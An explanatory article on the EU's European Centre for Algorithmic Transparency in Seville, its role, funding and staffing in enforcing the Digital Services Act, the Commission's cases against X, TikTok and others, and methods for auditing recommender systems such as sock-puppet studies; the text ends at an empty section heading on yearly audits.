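# The European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency and the enforcement of the Digital Services Act

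## The Digital Services Act and the Commission's technical centre in Seville

The European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency (ECAT) is a unit of the Joint Research Centre (JRC), the European Commission's in-house science service. It opened in Seville on 18 April 2023 and also has staff in Brussels and in Ispra, northern Italy. It mainly gives the Commission scientific and technical help in enforcing the Digital Services Act (DSA) against the largest online platforms and search engines. The DSA is a 2022 EU regulation on the duties of online intermediaries. Much of the centre's work concerns recommender systems, the algorithms that select and rank what each user sees. The centre only advises the Commission, which decides whether a company has broken the law and what penalty it faces.

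### What the DSA requires of the largest services

The DSA applies to intermediaries of every size, but its heaviest duties apply to services that reach at least 45 million people a month in the EU, roughly a tenth of the population. The Commission designates each of these as a very large online platform or a very large online search engine, and the service then has four months to comply. The Commission designated the first 17 platforms and two search engines on 25 April 2023, a week after the centre opened. By June 2026 the list had 23 platforms and two search engines, according to the Commission's *Overview of elements accounted for the estimation of the amount of external assigned revenues* (2026), its yearly estimate of the cost of supervision.

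Articles 34 and 35 matter most for the centre's work. Article 34 requires a very large service to assess, at least once a year, the systemic risks arising from its design, functioning and use. These risks fall into four groups: the spread of illegal content; harm to fundamental rights, including freedom of expression; harm to civic debate, elections and public security; and harm connected with gender-based violence, public health, minors and people's physical and mental well-being. The company must consider how its recommender systems, content moderation and advertising contribute to each. Article 35 requires it to reduce the risks it finds through reasonable, proportionate and effective measures, and lists changing the algorithm as one option. An independent auditor checks the company's compliance every year.

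Two further articles deal directly with recommender systems. Article 27 requires online platforms, except the smallest firms, to set out in their terms and conditions, in plain language, the main parameters of their recommender systems and why some count for more than others. A platform that offers several ways of ranking must let users switch between them easily. Article 38 also requires the very large services to offer at least one version of each recommender system that does not rely on profiling, meaning the automated use of personal data to predict a person's interests or behaviour.

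The Commission alone supervises the duties that apply only to very large services, including those in Articles 34, 35 and 38. It shares with national authorities the power to enforce the rest of the DSA, including Article 27, against those companies. It can fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover for a breach. It imposed the first fine under the DSA in December 2025, on the social network X.

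These rules are difficult for the Commission to supervise in practice. A lawyer can read a platform's terms and conditions and judge whether they explain the ranking. But the first assessment of whether the ranking pushes harmful videos towards teenagers comes from the company itself. To check that assessment, the Commission needs people who can test an algorithm or read its documentation critically. ECAT was meant to provide this expertise.

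### How the centre came to Seville

The Commission made its plans public in 2022, as the DSA was coming into force. The news site Innovation Origins reported at the time that 30 experts would work in Seville, and that the Commission had already hired ten and was looking for the other 20. According to Invest in Spain's *Seville Opens European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency Headquarters*, the ten were JRC researchers in Seville who worked on AI Watch, the Commission's observatory of artificial intelligence, and were to move to the new centre in January 2023. The plan for three sites also dates from 2022, when the Law Society of Ireland's *European Commission to set up algorithmic transparency unit* mentioned staff in Brussels and Ispra.

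Alberto Pena Fernández, an engineer who became head of the unit on 1 May 2023, explained the choice of Seville to the Spanish weekly *Alfa y Omega*, in an interview that Periódico Avenida reprinted. He said researchers there had been analysing AI for quite some time, so there was existing knowledge to build on. He also said the local authorities wanted to develop a technology hub, and the Commission saw an opportunity to work with them.

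Pena also said he expected the centre to study the companies' risk analyses and, where necessary, ask to examine their algorithms. If it found something wrong, it would build a case using scientific methods and present it to the authorities. This matches the official account of the centre's role. The DSA gives the power to impose penalties to the Commission, not to the EU's Court of Justice, as Pena said. The EU courts become involved when a company challenges the Commission's decision.

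According to *DSA enforcement* (2023), which the European Commission published on the day the centre opened, the centre's tasks include technical analysis of algorithms, help in examining the transparency reports and risk assessments that companies submit, and inspections of their systems "whenever required by the Commission". The Commission therefore decides when to call for inspections. Margrethe Vestager, then its executive vice-president for digital policy, promised that the team would "look under the hood" of the largest services.

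Research was part of the plan from the start, and the centre still divides its work along the same lines. The European Commission's *European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency* (2026), the centre's page on a Commission website, lists inspections and technical tests to support enforcement, along with advice on how regulators and outside researchers can get secure access to platform data. It also lists research on the long-term effects of algorithms on society, ways to measure systemic risks, and fairer and more transparent recommender systems. The centre also brings outside researchers together at a yearly workshop. The European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency's *ECAT Research Workshop 2026* (2026), a call for contributions, announced the third workshop for 25 November 2026, on how generative AI is changing platforms and their risks.

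### The centre and DG CONNECT

DG CONNECT, the Commission department for digital policy, runs the DSA cases. Sources differ slightly on how it relates to the centre. SwissCore's *Big Tech algorithms are now under close observation*, a 2023 report from the Swiss research office in Brussels, described ECAT as co-managed by the JRC and DG CONNECT. The centre's own page places it within the JRC, "working in close collaboration" with DG CONNECT. Sundorph and Pena Fernandez (2024), in a JRC publication, say the centre contributes expertise to supervision and enforcement, which are exclusively the Commission's responsibility.

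According to the accounts, DG CONNECT signs administrative agreements with the JRC and pays it for technical and scientific support, much as it does with other Commission departments that supply it with computing services. So the centre's scientists have a different chain of command from the officials who prepare the cases, but both ultimately answer to the Commission.

DG CONNECT can also draw on technical knowledge from outside ECAT. When it reorganised its DSA work in 2023, it set up three enforcement units, one of which provides technological and economic expertise. It has since recruited its own data scientists, and it hires contractors for particular subjects, such as recommender systems. A technical finding in a Commission decision may therefore come from ECAT in Seville, a DG CONNECT analyst in Brussels or a consultancy. Unless the Commission names ECAT, readers can only guess what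 part it played in a finding.

### How many people work there

The centre grew to roughly its planned size. The 2022 plan was for 30 experts, and SwissCore expected 30 to 40 people by the end of 2023. *Aportación científica a las políticas europeas* (Pena Fernández, 2025), a slide deck from a talk in Toledo in May 2025, shows 37 staff from 11 countries working at the three sites, 44% of them women.

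DG CONNECT's side has grown much faster. Its DSA enforcement team grew from 29 members in March 2023 to 69 that December, according to the European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2024), the first of its yearly reports on what DSA enforcement costs. For later years, the reports give staffing in full-time equivalents, which count two people who each spend half the year on a task as one. The 2025 report, which has the same title, gives about 81 for 2024, and the 2026 report, also with that title, gives about 138 for 2025. The Commission plans for 270 in both 2026 and 2027.

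These staff figures are not directly comparable. The figures of 81 and 138 cover only time spent on the supervisory tasks that company fees pay for, so they exclude general policy work on the DSA, and they include a few people outside DG CONNECT, for instance in the Commission's offices in the member states. The figure of 37 for ECAT is a headcount, and its staff also do research and work on the AI Act, the EU's law on artificial intelligence. Even so, ECAT was a small specialist group in 2025. The enforcement staff was several times its size, and the gap will widen if the Commission fills its planned posts.

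The Commission has been slow to hire. It expected to need 123 full-time equivalents in 2024 but had 81. It recruited 80 people in 2025, but later in the year than expected, which contributed to a large surplus of fee money.

### Who pays

Article 43 of the DSA requires the Commission to charge every provider of a very large service a yearly fee to pay for supervision. The Commission collects the fee one year and spends it the next.

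To set the fees for 2025, the Commission published an estimate in June 2024 that supervision in 2025 would cost €58.2 million, including staff, databases, contractors and travel. It divided this among the providers according to each service's average number of monthly users. No provider has to pay more than 0.05% of its worldwide profit in the preceding year (Euronews, 2025), so a company that makes no profit owes nothing. All the providers paid by the 31 December 2024 deadline except Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, which paid eight days late, with interest. The fees went into the EU budget as assigned revenue, which the Commission may spend only on a defined set of supervisory tasks. It spent €42.6 million in 2025 and plans to deduct the remaining €15.7 million from the fees for 2027. It expects supervision to cost €58.5 million that year, but plans to charge only €42.9 million.

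The fee is separate from any fine for breaking the DSA, and its cap is much lower. A company with a turnover of €100 billion and a profit of €20 billion would pay a fee of at most €10 million a year, but it could be fined up to €6 billion.

The table shows the fees alongside the spending, the staff and the sums that the Commission lists for ECAT. The 2026 row is based on the European Commission's *Overview of elements accounted for the estimation of the amount of external assigned revenues* (2025).

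| Year of spending | Fees charged the year before (€ million) | Spent on supervisory tasks (€ million) | Staff (full-time equivalents) | Listed for ECAT (€ million) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nov 2022 to Dec 2023 | none (EU budget) | 26.1 | 36 | no separate figure |
| 2024 | 45.2 | 45.8 | 81 | 7 |
| 2025 | 58.2 | 42.6 | 138 | 1 |
| 2026 | 54.8 | | 270 (planned) | no separate figure |
| 2027 | 42.9 (estimate) | | 270 (planned) | no separate figure |

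At first, no fee money went to the centre. SwissCore reported in 2023 that the JRC was financing it from its existing budget. However, the Commission's accounts for the period up to December 2023 include €15 million for agreements between its own departments, among them two between DG CONNECT and the JRC on risk assessment and algorithmic expertise. These two seem to refer to ECAT, although its name does not appear in the accounts.

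The European Commission's *Overview of elements accounted for the estimation of the amount of external assigned revenues* (2023) left the centre out of the costs that fees were to cover in 2024. It explained that other sources, in particular the Digital Europe Programme, an EU fund for digital technology, had provisionally financed the centre until 2025. Yet the accounts for 2024 list €7 million for the centre among the costs that the fees covered. Operating and administrative spending exceeded the estimate by €7.3 million that year. Since the two amounts are nearly equal, the payment to the centre may well be the main cause of the overrun, though the Commission does not say so.

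For 2025 the accounts list €1 million for the same service, again described as "technical and scientific support in investigations and enforcement policies". The item has moved from the heading for administrative agreements to the one for supervisory capacity-building. Neither cost report explains the lower figure, and the fee estimates for 2026 and 2027 mention the centre's work without giving its cost.

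The last column shows only one payment from fee income to the centre, so its fall of six-sevenths does not show that the Commission cut the centre's full budget by that much. In 2025 a contract agent, the cheapest category of staff, cost the Commission about €127,000 on average. At that rate the 37 people in Pena's slides would have cost about €4.7 million, excluding equipment and travel. A payment of €1 million could not have covered this, so most of the centre's money must have come from somewhere else, perhaps the JRC's own budget, the Digital Europe Programme or an earlier payment meant to last several years. The accounts do not show which.

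Measured by fee money alone, ECAT was a minor supplier to DG CONNECT in 2025. DG CONNECT also paid €5 million to the EU's Intellectual Property Office for expertise on counterfeits and similar risks, and €3.5 million for nine contracts with outside suppliers.

The fees are in dispute. In September 2025 the EU's General Court annulled the decisions that had set the 2023 fees for Facebook, Instagram and TikTok, as SCL's *General Court annuls European Commission's decisions setting supervisory fees* (2025) reported. It did so because the Commission had set out its method of counting users in the individual fee decisions, when it should have used a delegated act, a general measure that the European Parliament and the member states can block. The General Court's *TikTok Technology v Commission* (2025) temporarily kept the effects of the annulled decision in place so that the Commission could correct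 the fault without first refunding the money. Both judgments are under appeal. By March 2026 eleven cases over fees were pending, and Google, Amazon and Zalando were among the companies that had joined the litigation. All the providers had still paid their latest fees on time, so the litigation has not yet interrupted the funding of supervision.

### Should the experts sit inside the Commission?

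The think tank Bruegel argued in March 2026 that the EU should have a separate digital enforcement authority, because the Commission is under political pressure. The commissioners who adopt a decision against an American platform are also responsible for the EU's trade relations with the United States, so they may have reasons to delay a case that are unrelated to its merits.

ECAT's position gives only partial protection against this. Pena's slides describe the JRC as a provider of independent, evidence-based knowledge, and a scientist in Seville who reports to the JRC may well be freer than DG CONNECT's own officials to give it an unwelcome result. But the pressure that worries Bruegel comes later, when the Commission decides whether to act on a result, and a sound technical report cannot prevent the Commission from shelving the case. A separate authority would address that problem, and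 it could employ the centre's experts or buy their services as DG CONNECT does now. However, the EU would have to amend the DSA, which makes the Commission the sole supervisor of the heaviest duties. A new authority would also still be exposed to politics, because governments and the Parliament would decide on its powers and leadership.

Some members of the European Parliament have nearly the opposite objection, that recruiting enforcement staff builds a censorship apparatus. Campaigners outside the Parliament make a similar charge about the money. The Foundation for Freedom Online's *Big Tech Pays, Censorship Industry Collects* presents the Commission's published figures on fees and spending as the finances of a "censorship industry".

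The figures it cites for 2025 are accurate, and some of the money does go to outside contractors who work on subjects such as illegal content and gender-based violence. But nobody disputes that supervision costs money or who pays for it, and the figures are not evidence of censorship. Such evidence would have to come from the cases, for instance a decision that penalised a company for leaving lawful speech online. ECAT has no power to order a platform to remove anything. A more serious worry is that a company facing a fine of 6% of its turnover will delete lawful posts to be safe. That worry stems from the size of the penalty and the vagueness of some of the risks, and it would apply equally if the engineers worked for an independent authority.

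The Commission answers the two complaints only in general terms in its documents. On independence, its cost reports cite the exclusive competence that the DSA gives it and describe the yearly accounts as a way of holding it accountable to the Parliament and the member states. On censorship, its text for the opening of the centre lists the effect on freedom of expression among the risks that companies must assess and reduce, so a platform that suppresses lawful speech could in principle also be in breach. How reassuring these answers are depends on how the Commission conducts its cases, and little is public about the centre's part in them.

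## How the centre's technical work enters an enforcement case

The most detailed public account of the centre's casework is in the slides that Pena Fernández showed in Toledo in May 2025. He listed the centre's contributions to the DSA, including 68 formal requests for information, 10 formal proceedings (he named Meta, TikTok, AliExpress and Temu) and the monitoring of three elections. He also listed help with three delegated acts, mainly on researchers' access to data and on how to count a platform's users.

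The first two figures look like totals for the whole Commission, whose public log of DSA cases, counted service by service, lists 67 requests and 10 openings of proceedings up to the middle of that month. The centre may have worked on all of them, but Pena more likely gave the size of the caseload it supports. In its August 2024 newsletter, the centre reported "contributing to case investigations" over the summer, alongside work on delegated acts (European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency, 2024). Neither Pena nor the newsletter links a particular task to a particular case.

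User counting comes before any case because it determines which companies the Commission supervises directly. Companies report their own figures, and some are close to the threshold of 45 million users. The gaming platform Roblox, which the Commission designated on 31 August 2026 along with Reddit and ChatGPT, had reported 46.6 million. When the margin is this small, the method for excluding bots and duplicate accounts can determine whether the heaviest duties apply.

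### The company's risk assessment

Once a service is on the list, the Commission usually starts from the service's own yearly risk assessment. TikTok's report for 2025 shows why checking one takes expertise. Isola (2026), in *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?*, examined how the report dealt with "Concentrated Content", TikTok's term for repeated videos on similar themes. TikTok rated the wider risk category medium-high before its safeguards and medium after them. Its main safeguard is a set of "dispersion" models, which break up runs of videos that TikTok's rules allow but that may do harm through repetition. Yet to support the lower rating, TikTok cited its removals of videos that broke its rules on self-harm and dangerous challenges. The number of removals cannot show whether dispersion works, because dispersion acts on videos that stay up.

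A company can also leave a system out of its assessment. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, found that none of X's three yearly reports had assessed Grok, the AI chatbot on its platform. Whether the reports must cover Grok is a legal question, but the answer depends partly on how Grok connects to the platform, which engineers can establish.

The centre's official tasks have included helping to examine risk assessments since it opened. Pena's slides also list three completed reports on systemic risks. It is unclear whether these reports evaluated companies' assessments or covered the risks more generally.

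### Demands for information, data and explanations

Article 67 lets the Commission ask for information in two ways. It can send a simple request, which a company may decline to answer, though the Commission can fine it for a false or misleading answer. Or it can adopt a formal decision, which also lets it fine the company for not answering. These fines can reach 1% of worldwide annual turnover.

A technical unit can help most by knowing what to ask for. If the Commission asks only whether a safeguard works, it may get only a general reassurance. An engineer would ask for test results, because platforms often test a change by giving it to some users and withholding it from others. According to an internal review reported by Bloomberg and described in *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful ‘rabbit holes’* (Martin, 2026), TikTok ran such a test, withholding changes meant to prevent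 repeated exposure to harmful subjects from a control group of about 10% of its users.

Most of these requests never become public. The European Commission's cost report for 2025 gives a total of more than 80 for the year, but the log has only 11. The 68 requests on Pena's slides are therefore probably only those the Commission had announced.

Article 40(1) lets the Commission go beyond written questions and obtain any data it needs to check compliance. Article 40(3) lets it make a company explain the design, logic, functioning and testing of its algorithms, including its recommender systems. Specialists can specify which data to request, check that nothing is missing and compare the company's explanation with the data. Neither the slides nor the newsletter describes a case in which the centre worked with data obtained this way.

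### Interviews, inspections and orders to keep records

Article 68 allows the Commission to interview anyone who agrees, such as a former employee or an outside expert. Under Article 69, its inspectors can enter a company's offices, copy records and demand explanations of its IT systems and algorithms on the spot. They can bring experts, and this is where the centre's staff would come closest to fulfilling Vestager's promise to look under the hood. The log, which runs to 6 November 2026, lists no inspections, so the Commission has either not yet used the power or not announced using it.

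Article 72 lets the Commission monitor a company by ordering it to give access to its databases and algorithms and to keep relevant documents. The Commission can also appoint outside experts to help. Orders to keep documents are especially useful when a case concerns an algorithm, because engineers change ranking systems constantly and nobody can reconstruct what a system promoted in a particular week without the old records.

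The Commission used this power on 5 December 2024, when it ordered TikTok to preserve records relating to the Romanian elections. It opened formal proceedings against the company 12 days later. Romania's may be among the three elections that the centre monitored, but Pena does not name them in the slides.

### From formal proceedings to a decision

The Commission can use these powers before or after it opens formal proceedings. Opening proceedings means that it suspects a breach and may then impose interim measures, accept commitments or adopt a decision. If the evidence supports the suspicion, the Commission sends the company preliminary findings.

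The company then has the right to defend itself. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026), on scam advertisements, states that Meta may examine the documents in the investigation file and reply in writing. Meanwhile the Commission consults the European Board for Digital Services, which brings together the national regulators.

This stage is the hardest for technical evidence. The company's engineers know the system better than any regulator, and they can object that the test accounts behaved unlike real people or that the sample was too small. Whoever ran the tests therefore has to document them well enough to answer such objections. The Commission is also limited in how much it can keep secret, because a company can hardly challenge a test result without knowing how the Commission obtained it. Officials told journalists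 in November 2026, however, that they do not reveal their specific testing methods because platforms could then game them.

A case, or part of one, can end with commitments under Article 71. The company promises changes and the Commission makes the promise legally binding, without finding a breach. Specialists can judge beforehand whether the changes are likely to work and check afterwards whether the company has made them. The centre does not necessarily do this work. In AliExpress's case, the log refers to a monitoring trustee.

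If the Commission instead finds a breach, it can impose a fine and require a plan to correct the breach. It accepted such plans from X in July 2026 and from Temu in October.

### X: the fine, the recommender system and Grok

The Commission opened its first DSA proceedings on 18 December 2023, against X. They covered several matters, and the fine of €120 million that followed in December 2025 settled only some of them. Pingen, in *EU Fines X €120 Million in First DSA Non-Compliance Decision*, lists three breaches:

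- X's paid blue checkmark deceived users.
- Its public archive of advertisements was neither transparent nor reliably accessible.
- It obstructed researchers who wanted to study public data.

Tech Policy Press' *What the EU's X Decision Reveals About How the DSA Is Enforced* quotes the Commission's reasoning that X had once confirmed identities in advance, but now gave "verified" status to "anonymous paying subscribers" while keeping the checkmark's old visual design. None of the three breaches concerns how X ranks posts.

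The inquiry into ranking continued separately. On 17 January 2025 the Commission told X to hand over internal documents about its recommender system and recent changes to it. It also ordered the company to preserve documents about future changes until the end of that year, and asked for access to some of X's commercial APIs, the interfaces through which outside software can retrieve data from the platform.

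Combining these sources allows checks that no single source allows. If the documents show that engineers gave a signal more weight on a certain date, an analyst can use the API data to see whether some accounts suddenly reached more people afterwards. The Commission set up the centre to do this kind of work, but the log does not record who did it.

On 26 January 2026 the Commission extended its inquiry into X's recommender systems and opened a new investigation into Grok. Users had been asking the chatbot to undress people, including children, in photographs. Vergnolle cites an estimate by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, that Grok produced at least 23,000 sexualised images of children. The Commission's *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026) says officials will examine whether X assessed and reduced the risks,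 and whether it sent the Commission a special risk assessment before adding Grok's functions to the platform.

Both inquiries remain undecided. The log records no preliminary findings in either up to 6 November 2026, and Vergnolle was still waiting for the outcome of the Grok investigation on 3 December.

Little public information connects the centre with these cases. The Commission's announcement of January 2026 does not mention it, and X is not among the four companies on Pena's slides, although the Commission's proceedings against X must be among the ten. The centre reported the preliminary findings of July 2024, which led to the fine, as a news item in its newsletter and did not claim any part in them.

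### TikTok: Lite, addictive design and "rabbit holes"

The Commission's quickest result came in a case against TikTok. In April 2024 the company launched TikTok Lite in France and Spain. The app included a programme that rewarded users for activities such as watching videos. On 22 April the Commission opened proceedings, demanded information by formal decision and announced it intended to impose interim measures. TikTok suspended the programme within two days. On 5 August, 105 days after opening the case, the Commission made binding TikTok's commitment to withdraw the programme permanently and not to launch another that would circumvent the withdrawal. The centre reported this case in its newsletter too, without claiming a role in it.

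The case against TikTok's main app has taken much longer. The Commission opened proceedings on 19 February 2024 and issued preliminary findings on the app's addictive design on 6 February 2026. The Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach* (2026) lists infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and the highly personalised recommender system as features of that design. In the Commission's view, TikTok had ignored signs of compulsive use, such as how long minors use the app at night and how often people open it. It also considered TikTok's screen-time tools too easy to dismiss and its parental controls too demanding for parents.

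The Commission wants TikTok to change the basic design of its service. It suggested disabling infinite scroll over time, introducing effective screen-time breaks, including at night, and adapting the recommender system. *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) quotes a TikTok spokesperson who called the Commission's findings a "categorically false and entirely meritless depiction of our platform" and promised to challenge them by every available means.

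The Commission listed as evidence TikTok's risk assessments, internal data and documents, and answers to requests for information, along with a review of scientific research and interviews with experts in fields such as behavioural addiction. It did not list any tests of the app. It had listed such tests in an earlier case about TikTok's advertising archive, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory's *European Commission preliminarily findings*.

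The Commission's announcement of its February 2026 findings against TikTok does not name the centre, but there is circumstantial evidence that it contributed. In the August 2024 newsletter, Astrid Bertrand, a researcher who had joined the centre that year, wrote that she was gathering scientific evidence on social media addiction, particularly on design features and possible changes to them. She was also working on recommender systems and the risk of self-harm. The findings cover the same subjects, so her work may well have contributed to the review of research, though she did not mention TikTok. The full findings might show whether it did, but the Commission had not yet published them in early March, when Verfassungsblog (2026), a law blog, discussed the case.

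On 6 November 2026 the Commission issued further preliminary findings, this time on TikTok's recommender system. *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach* describes how the feed shows users more and more of a subject they show interest in, which can be harmful when the subject is sadness, isolation or body image. Officials said TikTok's safeguards do not work. For example, refreshing the feed helps only briefly, and the "not interested" button loses its effect after a while. They want TikTok to rely on what users explicitly say they want to see, not on signals such as how long they watch a video.

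This case drew much more on technical work. Martin reports that investigators obtained internal documents and data and analysed about 20,000 videos, with help from psychologists, psychiatrists and experts in system design. They chose videos that were legal and within TikTok's rules, so that the case would be about repetition rather than content that TikTok should have removed. One official said that the testing "didn't really need access to the exact algorithm". If a regulator can prove its case from internal documents and the feed's behaviour, it has less need to inspect the code, and the company has less to gain from guarding it.

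The officials in Martin's account do not mention the centre. The tests could have been run by the centre, DG CONNECT's own data scientists or a contractor. The centre's 2024 newsletter advertised a Commission tender for firms to support DSA case teams with "evidence gathering" and "compliance monitoring".

TikTok can still contest both sets of findings and a third set from July 2026 on the protection of minors. By early December the Commission had not adopted a final decision on any of them.

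### How many cases, and how long they take

The table counts the steps in the Commission's log by year. A step against both Facebook and Instagram counts once.

| Year | Proceedings opened | Preliminary findings | Commitments made binding | Fines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 1 | 0 | 0 | none |
| 2024 | 7 | 1 | 1 | none |
| 2025 | 4 | 5 | 2 | X, €120 million |
| 2026 (to 6 November) | 4 | 8 | 0 | Temu, €200 million; AliExpress, €550 million |

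The Commission's cost report gives higher totals than the log: 19 proceedings opened by the end of 2025 rather than 12, and seven preliminary findings in 2025 rather than five. Counting Facebook and Instagram separately closes only part of the gap, and the report does not explain the rest. The log also does not include the findings on scam advertisements of 3 December 2026, or Meta's commitments to make it easier to report illegal content and challenge moderation decisions, described in the European Commission's *Commission accepts Meta’s commitments under the DSA to simplify reporting illegal content*.

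The cases have been slow, as critics often complain. The Commission took 19 months to fine Temu, almost two years to fine X and 28 months to fine AliExpress. It issued its findings on scam advertisements 31 months after opening proceedings against Meta. The inquiry into X's recommender system is almost three years old. Vergnolle thinks the Grok case is the one to watch, because nobody seriously disputes that sexual images of children are illegal. If the Commission cannot enforce the law there, she doubts that it can do so on disinformation or addictive design.

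The Commission usually answers that the DSA sets no deadline, and that how long a case takes depends on its complexity, the company's cooperation and the rights of defence. In November 2026 officials added that they had spent two and a half years developing "amongst the world's most advanced investigatory infrastructures".

That may explain much of the delay in the TikTok case, since no regulator had challenged a recommender system in this way before, as far as the officials knew. It does not explain why the fine against X took two years. Anyone can see what a blue checkmark looks like and try to search an archive of advertisements, so the technical work probably did not delay that decision. The TikTok Lite case was quick largely because the company gave up a new and dispensable product, and it is unlikely to give up its main feed.

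Officials also said they were looking at similar effects on other platforms. If the lack of tools was the main obstacle, the next findings against a recommender system should take much less time than the 32 months the Commission needed for TikTok's.

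## How the risks of recommender systems are tested and studied

Investigators could test TikTok's feed without its code because anyone with an account can observe what a recommender system does. It is harder to show that the ranking, rather than the user's own taste, led to what the user saw.

Researchers at the centre have published a guide to the available methods, *How to investigate algorithmic-driven risks in online platforms and search engines?* (Panigutti, Fano Yela et al., 2025). They gathered about 300 studies, selected 40 for full reading and sorted them by purpose. Some studies uncover a previously unnoticed risk, as when users of Booking.com found that the site inflated low review scores. Others vary a system's inputs to find out which signals matter, or examine how buttons and layouts steer people. The most rigorous studies measure how much an algorithm adds to a known risk.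 According to its disclaimer, the paper does not state the Commission's position. It therefore shows what the centre's staff consider sound practice, but does not show which methods the Commission uses in its cases.

A tester first has to turn a broad legal risk into a question they can answer with data. *Auditing Recommender Systems* (Meßmer and Degeling, 2023) suggests doing this by writing scenarios. For example, "harm to mental well-being" might become a young adult in a personal crisis whose timeline fills with posts about self-harm. The centre seems to work similarly, since Pena Fernández lists guidance on more than 40 risk scenarios among its contributions to the DSA.

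### Documents, code and platform data

An analyst with inside access can read design documents, source code and the results of past tests. These show what the engineers wanted the system to do. Meßmer and Degeling recount, for instance, that Facebook once gave an emoji reaction five times the weight of a "like" when it ranked posts. An outsider could hardly have worked out that figure from the feed.

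Reading a recommender system's code does not show what a particular teenager will see, because the system keeps learning from its users. Platforms also don't have a single algorithm to read. YouTube alone has at least six features that recommend content, each a separate technical product. Even a platform's own explanations for its recommendations can be wrong. *Beyond the Checkbox* (Solarova, Mesarčík et al., 2026) cites a test in which TikTok gave the reason "You commented on similar videos" for 34% of the videos it showed to accounts that had never commented.

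A platform's logs come closer to showing what people experience. An analyst can use them to count how often users of each age saw a certain kind of video and to check what those users had watched before. The logs cover more real users than any outside study can, but they do not establish cause. For example, teenagers who see many diet videos may have searched for them. The results also depend on which videos are classified as harmful.

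Outside researchers usually get much less data. Through an API, they receive only what the company chooses to release, which may leave out what users saw. They can instead scrape the site, using a program to copy its public pages, but platforms often forbid this, and a new page layout can break the program. The DSA has added a public database of platforms' reasons for moderation decisions and public archives of the advertisements they carry, but neither records which lawful videos a feed promoted.

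### Donated data and surveys

Volunteers can fill part of this gap. They install a browser extension that records their feed, or request their personal data under EU data protection law and pass it on. This gives researchers feeds from real users. However, volunteers may differ from other users, and the platforms do not deliver personal data in a standard format.

Surveys and interviews collect information that logs do not contain, such as how people feel and what they think a platform does to them. They depend on respondents' memory and honesty, and they rarely show cause. Bertoni, Centeno and Cachia (2025), in an analysis for the JRC, used data on more than 40,000 adolescents in four EU countries and found that excessive social media use was associated with depression and anxiety. The heavy use may have contributed to the distress, or distressed adolescents may have used social media more.

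### Experiments and test accounts

A controlled experiment, like TikTok's test with a control group, can distinguish between these possibilities if the company assigns users to the groups at random. Normally only the company can run such an experiment on its live ranking system, and it decides what to measure and whether to publish the results. An experiment that lasts a few weeks can also miss harm that builds up over a year.

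Sock-puppet audits let outsiders test a recommender system much like they would in an experiment. The researcher creates two accounts with the same age, location and type of phone, has them behave identically except in one respect, and compares what the platform recommends. The researcher also runs pairs with no differences to measure how much feeds vary by chance. Panigutti and colleagues describe a study of TikTok that used paired accounts in this way and found that following a creator changed the feed more than the other actions tested.

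Test accounts are only as realistic as the script they follow. Automated accounts can run in large numbers, but they need a lot of computing power and often break the platform's terms of service. Accounts operated by hand are more flexible but much slower. Some researchers also use test accounts to publish advertisements or posts, which may affect real users.

Much of the existing evidence comes from outside Europe. *Mapping the Field of Algorithm Auditing* (2024), a review of 176 studies, found a strong skew towards the United States and the English language. A safeguard that works in English may fail in Greek or Romanian, so the Commission cannot rely on this research alone.

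### A worked example: the Dublin study

*Recommending Toxicity* (Baker, Ging and Andreasen, 2024) reports a small sock-puppet audit done for Dublin City University's Anti-Bullying Centre with funding from Ireland's Department of Justice. The European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency, which did not conduct the study, interviewed Ging for the outside-research section of its August 2024 newsletter.

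The researchers set up ten blank phones, five with TikTok and five with YouTube Shorts. On each platform, they used two accounts, one for a 16-year-old and one for an 18-year-old, to look for gym videos, sport and video games. They used two more accounts for users of the same ages to look for content from the "manosphere", a loose network of anti-feminist and male-supremacist groups. The fifth account, for a 16-year-old, was a control, which they used without looking for anything in particular.

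Each phone went through eight rounds of 50 recommended videos, 400 in all. Between rounds, the researchers searched for terms that suited the account, then watched and liked the top five results. During the rounds, they scrolled past most videos after a few seconds but watched and liked any manosphere, anti-feminist, racist or anti-LGBTQ content.

| Share of recommended videos | YouTube Shorts | TikTok |
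|---|---|---|
| "Alpha masculinity" | 32.4% | 12.8% |
| Anti-feminism and misogyny | 23.9% | 8.3% |
| Reactionary right | 3.5% | 11.2% |
| Conspiracy | 1.7% | 2.4% |
| **All toxic content** | **61.5%** | **34.7%** |
| Toxic content, accounts seeking the manosphere | 71.4% | 32.5% |
| Toxic content, accounts seeking gym, sport and games | 51.6% | 36.6% |

Toxic videos appeared within 23 minutes on every account that searched for something, and their share rose as the test went on. Baker and colleagues report a share of 76% on TikTok and 78% on YouTube Shorts in the last round. The averages of their figures for individual accounts are somewhat lower, at 71.5% and 74.5%, but the rise is steep by either measure.

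The researchers liked every problematic video they saw, so the rise in toxic videos on YouTube Shorts shows how the system responds to a boy who does the same. The 61.5% figure is not an estimate of how much of what boys in general see there is toxic. Many boys would scroll past some of these videos, and a test account cannot show how many would, or whether the videos change what a boy believes or how he feels.

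The numbers also depend heavily on what counts as toxic. More than half of the YouTube total is "alpha masculinity", meaning videos that promote dominance, physical strength and emotional restraint as the measure of a man. Without that category, the totals fall to 29.1% on YouTube Shorts and 21.9% on TikTok. Each group had only two accounts, so chance may explain why the TikTok accounts that searched for sport and games received slightly more toxic content than those that sought it.

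The most telling result comes from only two YouTube accounts, registered to 18-year-old men. They received manosphere videos within the first two minutes, before the researchers had searched for anything, so later searches and likes cannot explain those videos. The study also shows that in 2024 both platforms recommended this material to accounts registered to 16-year-olds, but only a new test could show whether they still do.

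Baker and colleagues also describe a 2023 study by Amnesty International that made more use of a comparison group. After five or six hours on TikTok, nearly half the videos shown to its automated accounts were about mental health and potentially harmful, roughly ten times the volume shown to accounts with no interest in the subject. This ratio is more useful to a regulator than a percentage alone because it measures how strongly the feed responds to a user's interest.

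### The yearly independent audits

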